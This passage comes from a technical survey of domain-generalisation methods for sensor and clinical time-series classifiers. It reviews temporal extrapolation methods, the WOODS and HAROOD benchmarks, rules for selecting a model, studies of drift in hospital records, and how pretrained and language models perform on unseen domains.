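FreKoo++ is best on all six datasets, and both methods that model the path do much better than ERM on most of them. None of these datasets consists of signals. Yu and colleagues also ran tests on seven datasets with evenly spaced dates. The closest to sensor recordings are those on electricity demand, the energy use of household appliances and the state of a space shuttle, but the classifier takes them as rows of features rather than windows of a recording. On electricity demand, the error rate was 23.0% with ERM, 10.1% with FreKoo++ and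 9.2% with its predecessor, FreKoo.

The artificial datasets suit the method particularly well. In 2-Moons, two crescent-shaped groups of points rotate by 18 degrees per unit of time. The training period covers about one and three-quarter turns, so the test domains repeat orientations that the classifier has already seen, and recognising the cycle is enough to solve the task.

In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) set a harder version with a single turn, of which the last quarter is unseen. Their method, LoTiC, starts from a large pretrained model and lets only a small matrix change over time. With a 66-million-parameter language model, it reduced the error rate from 18.5% to 0.6%. By default the matrix follows $F_t=\exp(tW)$, where training determines $W$. This formula can represent rotation at a constant speed, which is how the dataset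 changes.

LoTiC's gains were smaller on real drift. On school portraits, it lowered the error rate from 13.8% to 9.3%. On news headlines, the error rate fell from 29.2% to 28.4% with the same small language model, and from 19.3% to 19.0% with one of 8 billion parameters. On titles of scientific papers, the larger model did slightly better when Cai and colleagues simply fine-tuned it on one year after another than when they used LoTiC.

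Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* that earlier temporal methods struggle to beat ERM on larger benchmarks and can do worse. On satellite images from later years, ERM averaged 59.8% accuracy, while two temporal methods reached only 50.8% and 48.7%. Their method fine-tunes a copy of the model for each past date, forecasts where the next copy would lie, and averages the copies with more weight on those near the forecast. It reached 62.5%, but averaging models without regard to dates gave 60.8%.

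This averaging is more conservative than FreKoo++. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result always lies between past models. The method can follow drift that returns to earlier conditions, but it cannot extrapolate beyond them.

### Extrapolating one change or preparing for many

AdaRNN and DIVERSIFY try to make the classifier insensitive to the changes they find in the training data, whichever direction those changes take next. Temporal methods assume one direction. The example with the 20-week cycle shows the errors each choice can cause. The last column uses the average of all 16 past values as a rough stand-in for a model that ignores dates.

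| What happens after week 15 | True value in week 20 | Error of the forecast | Error of the last model | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cycle continues | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| The drift stops | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A sudden return to the state of week 10 | −2.25 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 1.95 |

Extrapolation is the best choice only in the first row. In the last row it is the worst, because the forecast moves away from the state that returns. FreKoo++ could learn such returns as another mode only if they happened at regular intervals.

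Extrapolation can also fail when a sudden break follows a past that looks smooth. In Gagnon-Audet and colleagues' coloured videos, the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the second frame, 80% in the third and 10% in the fourth. A straight line through the first two rates predicts 70% for the fourth frame, so a classifier built on that forecast would still rely on colour and be wrong about 90% of the time.

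Preparing for drift in every direction can discard useful information. If a gas sensor's response weakens at a steady rate, the strength of that response still carries information about the gas when the sensor's age is taken into account. Distribution matching tends to discard response strength because it differs between periods, whereas a temporal method can keep it and adjust for the sensor's age. Both approaches would fail on a change without precedent in the training data, such as the first time someone wears a bracelet the wrong way round.

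EMG recordings contain several of these changes at once. Fatigue develops gradually during a session, which suits extrapolation, but a rest can reverse it at any moment. Taking the bracelet off and putting it back on causes a sudden change. Drift across the training wearers can't be extrapolated to a new wearer, because the order of the training wearers is arbitrary. Temporal methods are therefore better suited to a single device that ages over months, such as a gas sensor, than to one that passes between people.

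## Many methods under one protocol, and the problem of choosing a model

Most of the results so far come from researchers who compared their own method with baselines they had set up themselves, which can favour their method. A benchmark reduces this bias by running many methods with the same code, the same networks and the same number of attempts, but someone still has to choose which of the resulting networks to use. Every method also has settings, such as the penalty weight $\alpha$, and whoever chooses them cannot know how well each choice would work for a new wearer.

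### Rules for choosing a network

Benchmarks usually hold out one domain at a time for testing, as in the EMG experiments with four groups of wearers. For each test domain, researchers train many networks with different settings and use a selection rule to choose which network's test accuracy to report.

Training-domain validation sets aside part of every training domain, often a fifth, and picks the network with the highest average accuracy on that part. Cross-validation by domain leaves out one training domain at a time and picks the settings that work best on the domain left out. This is closer to the real task, but it takes several times as many training runs. Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on the test domain, which shows how accurate the best available network was.

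The artificial signals of Spurious-Fourier show how much the rule for choosing a model can matter. Suppose one trained network relies on the misleading low frequency and another on the invariant high frequency. Their scores under each rule are determined by how often each frequency agrees with the label.

| Selection rule | Low-frequency network | High-frequency network | Network chosen | Its test accuracy |
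|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85% | 75% | Low frequency | 10% |
| Cross-validation by domain | 85% | 75% | Low frequency | 10% |
| Oracle selection | 10% | 75% | High frequency | 75% |

Cross-validation by domain fails because the shortcut works in both training domains, so leaving out either of them does not expose it.

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues ran nine methods on these signals and on the two sets of coloured videos. They tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the search three times. Under training-domain validation, every method scored between 9% and 11% on all three datasets. The table shows the results when they instead chose among the fully trained networks by accuracy on the test domain.

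| Method | Spurious-Fourier, training-domain validation | Spurious-Fourier, oracle | Videos, shift between sources, oracle | Videos, shift over time, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9% | 12.1% | 30.3% | 28.6% |
| GroupDRO | 10.1% | 21.5% | 33.5% | 24.8% |
| IRM | 10.3% | 58.8% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| V-REx | 10.4% | 63.7% | 49.7% | 50.6% |

V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between domains, had therefore produced networks that relied mostly on the high frequency. These networks did worse on the training domains than those that followed the low frequency, so training-domain validation did not select them. ERM gained almost nothing from oracle selection because none of its settings produced such a network.

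On the videos, IRM and V-REx beat ERM by a wide margin but score hardly better than guessing. The task has two classes, so a network that has learned nothing scores 50%, and oracle selection would choose it over a network that follows the colour and scores 10%.

One could instead choose the network whose accuracy differs least between the training domains, which in Spurious-Fourier would favour a network that relies on the high frequency. But a network that guesses also has equal accuracy in every domain, so the rule would also need a minimum accuracy, and the training data provide no basis for setting it.

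### Results on the real recordings in WOODS

The choice of rule matters much less on the five real classification tasks in WOODS. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues used a milder oracle for these tasks. They took each network at the point in training where its validation accuracy was highest, then compared these versions on the test domain.

| Method | Compares training domains | Average accuracy, training-domain validation | Average accuracy, oracle |
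|---|---|---|---|
| IB-ERM | No | 67.6% | 69.2% |
| ERM | No | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| SD | No | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| CondCAD | Yes | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| CAD | Yes | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| IRM | Yes | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Transfer | Yes | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| V-REx | Yes | 59.6% | 60.6% |

IB-ERM adds a penalty to ERM that limits how much information the features carry, and SD (spectral decoupling) penalises large outputs. Neither compares domains, and all six methods that do scored below ERM under both rules. IRM and V-REx, the two that benefited most from the oracle on the synthetic data, are among the three worst here.

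V-REx fell furthest behind ERM on the sleep recordings from different machines, scoring 48.6% against ERM's 62.8%, perhaps because its penalty made predictions worse for the easier machines. With a weak enough penalty, V-REx would be equivalent to ERM, so the 14-point gap suggests that the random search seldom tried penalties that weak.

IB-ERM leads ERM by only about 1 point, less than the 2 points that ERM gains from the oracle. Most of IB-ERM's lead comes from two datasets. On sign language, it is 3.9 points ahead, but each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead is only 1.4 times its standard error. On sleep staging across age groups, the lead is 2.2 points, or 2.3 standard errors, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

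In the electricity and emotion datasets, every domain appears in training, so one can also choose a network by its validation score on the worst domain. Doing so did not reliably improve worst-domain performance, which is the quantity of interest. ERM's worst-domain error on electricity rose from 397 to 404, and its worst-domain accuracy on emotions fell from 57.7% to 56.3%. The worst domains may be too small for their validation scores to be reliable.

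### HAROOD: sixteen methods, four kinds of shift

Lu, Zhu and Wang presented *HAROOD* at the KDD conference in August 2026. It compares 16 methods on six datasets from body-worn sensors, most of which DIVERSIFY's designers had also used.

| Shift | Datasets | Held-out domains |
|---|---|---|
| New people | DSADS, USC-HAD, UCI-HAR, PAMAP2, EMG, WESAD | 25 |
| New sensor position | DSADS | 5 |
| New dataset | DSADS, USC-HAD, UCI-HAR, PAMAP2 | 4 |
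| New period | PAMAP2, EMG, WESAD | 12 |

For each of the 46 held-out domains, all 16 methods were trained with 20 settings and three random starts per setting, once with a small convolutional network and once with a Transformer. The total was $46\times20\times3\times16\times2=88{,}320$ networks.

No method was best in every setting. CORAL was best for new people in DSADS, URM (a method that spreads the features evenly) was best for new people in UCI-HAR, and plain ERM was best for new sensor positions. To get an overall order, Lu, Zhu and Wang ranked the methods on each task and added up the ranks. The table shows how much that order depends on the backbone when training-domain validation is used to choose the model.

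| Method | Rank with the convolutional network | Rank with the Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ERM++ | 1 | 14 |
| LAG | 12 | 3 |
| ANDMask | 14 | 1 or 2 |
| DDLearn | 15 | 15 |

ERM++, which is ERM with an improved training recipe, ranked first with the convolutional network. This is another sign that careful training can matter as much as a method for handling domains. Ordinary ERM ranked 11th with the same network, so it did worse here than in WOODS. On DSADS, 13 of the other 15 methods had a higher F1 score than ERM, and CORAL's was 4 points higher.

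Ranks also exaggerate small differences. On UCI-HAR almost all methods score about equally well, so chance largely determines their order. That order still counts as much as the order on a task where methods differ widely.

Oracle selection added nearly 2 points on average, about as much as ERM gained in WOODS, and left the order of the methods largely unchanged. If these recordings contain shortcuts that reverse as sharply as the one in Spurious-Fourier, hardly any of the networks avoided them, because oracle selection would have picked those that did. The drop in performance on new domains is at least as likely to have other causes, such as too few people in the training data.

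LAG and DDLearn were designed for activity recognition, and neither outperformed the other methods as clearly as it had in its original paper. Lu, Zhu and Wang suggest that adapting both to a common codebase may be responsible. This explanation deserves some weight, but Wang Lu and Jindong Wang co-developed both methods and had no obvious reason to weaken them.

They are also the lead authors of DIVERSIFY, which *HAROOD* lists as covering three of the four shifts but does not test. The results for LAG and DDLearn suggest that a method that leads in its own paper may not lead under a common protocol, even when the same people run the tests. DIVERSIFY's published lead over the runner-up deserves the same caution.

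### Time, window length and network size

To test for shift over time, Lu, Zhu and Wang sorted each recording's windows by time, cut them into quarters and held out each quarter in turn. The same people appear in all four quarters. In three of the four tests, the training data include later data than the test quarter, so only the test on the last quarter resembles real use.

On EMG gestures they repeated this experiment with windows of 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds.

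| Method | 100 ms | 200 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.4% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| DANN | 73.4% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| CORAL | 77.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Fish | 77.7% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Fishr | 77.4% | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| V-REx | 62.7% | 65.2% | 76.1% |
| ERM++ | 64.7% | 69.4% | 73.3% |
| MLDG | 25.4% | 24.1% | 25.8% |

Fish favours training steps on which the domains' gradients agree, and Fishr matches the variance of those gradients across domains. Both beat ERM by 2 to 6 points at every window length. DIVERSIFY's matching step is modelled on DANN, which did not clearly beat ERM at any length. V-REx's results varied by 13 points with window length, which is a choice about data preparation rather than generalisation.

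Lu, Zhu and Wang write that ERM++ dominates on shifts over time with the convolutional network, but on this dataset it scored below ERM at all three lengths. Any dominance must therefore come from the other two datasets.

The size of the network also affects how much a method helps. On EMG, Fish's lead over ERM was 11 points with a small network, 7 with a medium one and 4 with a large one, and CORAL's lead shrank from 4 points to 1. DIVERSIFY's gain also shrank when Lu and colleagues replaced its small network with a Transformer. A method that helps a small network on a wristband may therefore add little to a larger one.

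The benchmark's main limit is that it tried only twenty settings per method, which puts any method that depends on careful tuning at a disadvantage. MLDG scored about 25% on a task with six gestures, and Lu, Zhu and Wang think their search probably missed the settings it needs. DIVERSIFY would be at a disadvantage too, because its number of sub-domains and two adversarial strengths need tuning. Recurrent networks scored below 30% with every method, so they too probably never trained properly. For readers unsure which method to use, Lu, Zhu and Wang recommend CORAL, Fish or Fishr, which did reasonably well in most conditions but did not often come first.

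### Hospital records over twelve years

Hospital records allow tests with years between training and use, a much longer gap than a quarter of a recording session. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used the records of about 39,000 intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital, divided into four three-year periods. Four hours after admission, a network had to predict death within a week, a long stay, sepsis or the need for a ventilator.

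For sepsis, the AUC of a network trained on data from 2008–2010 fell by 0.09 when they tested it on data from 2017–2019. They then trained on all the data up to 2016 with ERM, CORAL, MMD, adversarial matching, IRM and GroupDRO, treating each period as a domain. Some methods were significantly better than ERM and others significantly worse, but the differences were always small. Giving the matching methods up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 did not help.

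They translate the sepsis results into what would happen to 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors acted on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data | Method | Tested on | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | ERM | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | ERM | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | ERM | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016 and unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 | Adversarial matching | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
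| 2017–2019 | ERM | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Six more years of data made more difference than adversarial matching, and data from the test period itself reduced the false alarms further.

Guo and colleagues chose the settings on patients from 2014–2016, the training period closest in time to the test data. This is a sensible compromise when domains have dates, because it tests the model slightly forward in time without using future data. The search mostly selected penalties too weak to affect training. Stronger penalties did not improve the results, so the selection rule cannot explain why the methods failed.

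The evidence has limits for anyone working with signals. The network's inputs were counts of diagnoses and prescriptions and summaries of measurements, not recordings, and the comparison did not include AdaRNN or DIVERSIFY.

Other clinical studies disagree about whether these methods help with shifts between hospitals. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across the hospitals of eICU, a database of intensive-care records. On the same database, *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) reports gains from every method it tested. For readmissions, the AUC was 0.513 with ordinary training, 0.543 with DANN, 0.583 with IRM and highest, at 0.621, with the paper's own method, which infers its domains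 as DIVERSIFY does. The results may differ because the tasks do, and because a baseline barely above chance leaves more room for improvement. Gains also tend to be larger when researchers test a method of their own.

Some shifts have a documented cause. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* found that predictive performance fell slightly from year to year but sharply in October 2015, when American hospitals switched to a new version of the diagnosis codes. The part of the method that matches the distributions of old and new codes raised the AUC slightly, from 0.606 to 0.619.

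### Pretraining on patient histories

Part of the same group then tried pretraining, which trains a network on a large body of unlabelled data before it learns the task. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023), a Transformer learned to predict the next day's medical codes from the histories of patients at Stanford's hospitals. The researchers froze the Transformer, trained a simple classifier on its features with data from 2009–2012, and compared that classifier with one of the same kind trained on counts of codes.

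| Outcome | Loss of AUC by 2017–2021, counts of codes | Loss of AUC by 2017–2021, pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 4.4% | 7.3% |

For long stays, the loss averaged 4.5% with counts and 1.3% with pretrained features. Pretraining therefore slowed the decay for two outcomes and sped it up for a third. It also gave a higher initial AUC for every outcome except readmission. Its effect on calibration (how well predicted risks matched actual rates) was mixed.

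Accuracy improved further with more pretraining data, but this may be partly because the larger sets also included more recent years, which were closer in time to the test data, as with the extra six years in the Boston study.

The evidence so far concerns one hospital system. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) tested a pretrained model at another hospital, on data partly from the COVID-19 pandemic. The model transferred poorly when predicting intensive-care admission and ventilation, but improved substantially after further training on local data. This extra training is useful in practice, but a model that has had it is no longer being tested on the OOD task.

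### What is unseen for a pretrained model?

WOODS, by Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, left open whether large-scale pretraining would help with time series. Many pretrained models now exist, and they make it harder to say what counts as an unseen domain, because the pretraining data may include the test recordings or others of the same kind.

Testing on data recorded after a model's release rules out the possibility that the model saw the test data in training. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared six pretrained forecasting models with seven other methods on series from 2026, all newer than the models. The pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of series. A classical method ranked first on Danish electricity data, and on exchange rates no method was distinguishable from repeating past values.

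The largest gain was on weekly page views of Wikipedia articles, where the error was 28% below that of the best classical method. Page views also make up most of the data on which Google pretrained one of the models, TimesFM. Page views might suit pretrained models in general, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the pretrained models with each other on identical series. The TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places above Amazon's Chronos models on page views, but only 0.09 places above them on everything else.

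Differences in difficulty between series cannot explain this, because both families forecast the same series. The effect is modest, though, and rests on one kind of data from one model's training set. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi present it as an association. They conclude that using a test set from after the training period rules out memorised answers but not familiarity with the domain, and they ask for tests on whole domains absent from the pretraining data.

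The distinction applies equally to classification. A gesture classifier pretrained on thousands of recordings from one type of bracelet can learn how that bracelet drifts, slips and saturates, even though none of the recordings come from a new wearer. If the new wearer uses the same type, the classifier has already learned much of what ERM would have to learn from a few dozen people. This helps users, but the advantage may disappear with a different sensor.

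Developers often don't guarantee that a model is tested on an unseen domain. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) excludes any overlap between its pretraining data and its two main benchmarks, so the benchmark datasets are new to the model, but the kinds of signal may not be. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) likewise tests transfer to a dataset absent from pretraining. It also notes that the developers of ICareFM, an earlier intensive-care model, had released neither the model nor the code, which makes claims about transfer hard for outsiders to check.

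### Pretrained classifiers and language models

Much of the recent work on pretrained classifiers does not test OOD generalisation, even when it uses the term "zero-shot". Fang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification*, point out that the term usually means only that the pretrained network was not trained on the new dataset. Researchers freeze the network, use it to compute features for the dataset's labelled training examples, train a classifier on those features and test it on the rest of the same dataset.

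Fang and colleagues replace the trained classifier with in-context learning, in which the model reads the labelled examples as part of its input and labels the test examples in the same pass. This method still needs labels from the new dataset, and in their main version they also trained a small connecting layer on the training examples of the 128 benchmark datasets. *TimEE* (2026) reports that another in-context model beats all earlier pretrained models on the same 128 datasets, again using their standard training and test splits.

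Even on familiar data, the benefit of pretraining can be small. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) compared seven pretrained models with randomly initialised copies of the same architectures. It trained four kinds of classifier on the frozen features, using up to 27 datasets per model. Pretraining raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average. Only NuTime's gain, 5.2 points, was significant after correction for multiple tests.

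On the 24 datasets that all methods could handle, the best pretrained model, Mantis, averaged 73.1%. ROCKET, an older method that trains a linear classifier on random convolutional features, averaged 75.4%. The comparison slightly favours ROCKET, because Mantis's figure is averaged over four classifiers, some of which suit it less well. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim did not fine-tune the pretrained models, which might have improved their results. They also used the standard splits, so they did not test whether pretraining helps more on a new person or device, where it might well matter most.

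Language models have produced both very poor and very good results on activity recognition. Lu, Zhu and Wang gave raw sensor readings from USC-HAD to GPT-OSS:120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and asked it to name the activity. It was right about 5.5% of the time, while ERM scored 65% to 67%. Guessing at random among the 12 activities would give about 8%. The language model received no labelled examples and is now old, so this result doesn't show what current models can do.

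In *CHEAR* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, the language model gets much more help. The system works in four steps:

1. It uses Mantis to turn each window into a vector, and finds the most similar labelled windows in a reference collection.
2. Before any testing, it records which activities this search tends to confuse from one person to another, and groups those activities together.
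3. For a new window, the language model reads a summary of the search results and discards groups, then single activities, until a few candidates remain.
4. For pairs that are easy to confuse, such as walking and climbing stairs, it also reads a comparison of statistics that distinguish the two.

Accuracy on new people averaged 86.8% over eight datasets. The correct activity remained among the candidates for 96.4% of windows, so about 4 percentage points of the error come from discarding it too early and about 10 from choosing the wrong candidate at the end.

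Accuracy across datasets was even higher, at 88.8%, although a change of dataset is usually harder than a change of person. The reference collection in this test comes from the new dataset, so the system has labelled examples from the same sensors, which makes the result closer to calibration than to OOD generalisation.

Testing language models on public datasets raises a further doubt, because developers train these models on much of the internet, which may include those datasets. Lu, Zhu and Wang cite a 2024 paper by Haresamudram and colleagues whose title warns that large language models memorise sensor datasets. A high score on a well-known dataset could therefore reflect memorisation, and new recordings would be the safest test.

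None of these studies compares current pretrained models with CORAL, Fish or DIVERSIFY on the same held-out wearers. Jian, Yang and Jiao came closest with a fine-tuned GPT-2 that beat DIVERSIFY, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and their method also changed the training in other ways.

### A checklist for reading results

Published accuracies for new domains are easier to interpret with a few questions in mind:

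1. Who and what is new in the test data? A new recording session, a new person and a new device are different tests. If the classifier is meant to stay in use for months, all the training data should be older than the test data. For a pretrained model, the question extends to the pretraining data.
2. Do training and test windows overlap? Researchers should divide the recordings first and cut the windows afterwards. When they split a single recording by time and windows overlap by half, leaving out one window at the boundary removes the shared samples. The same applies to validation data, or the settings will suit the training wearers too closely.
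3. Which data determined the settings? A phrase such as "best OOD performance" usually means that the researchers looked at the test domain. The more settings they tried, the more this flatters the result.
4. Did the baselines get the same chances? They need as many attempts as the new method, and a backbone that suits the task. An ERM score far below what others report on the same dataset is a warning sign, although different splits can also cause it.
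5. What do the error bars measure? Repeating a run with new random weights shows how much the training varies. It does not show how much accuracy varies between wearers, and four held-out groups are a small sample from which to judge the next one.
6. How bad is the worst domain? Accuracies of 90%, 90%, 90% and 40% have a higher average than four of 77%, but one wearer group in four would find the device close to useless.
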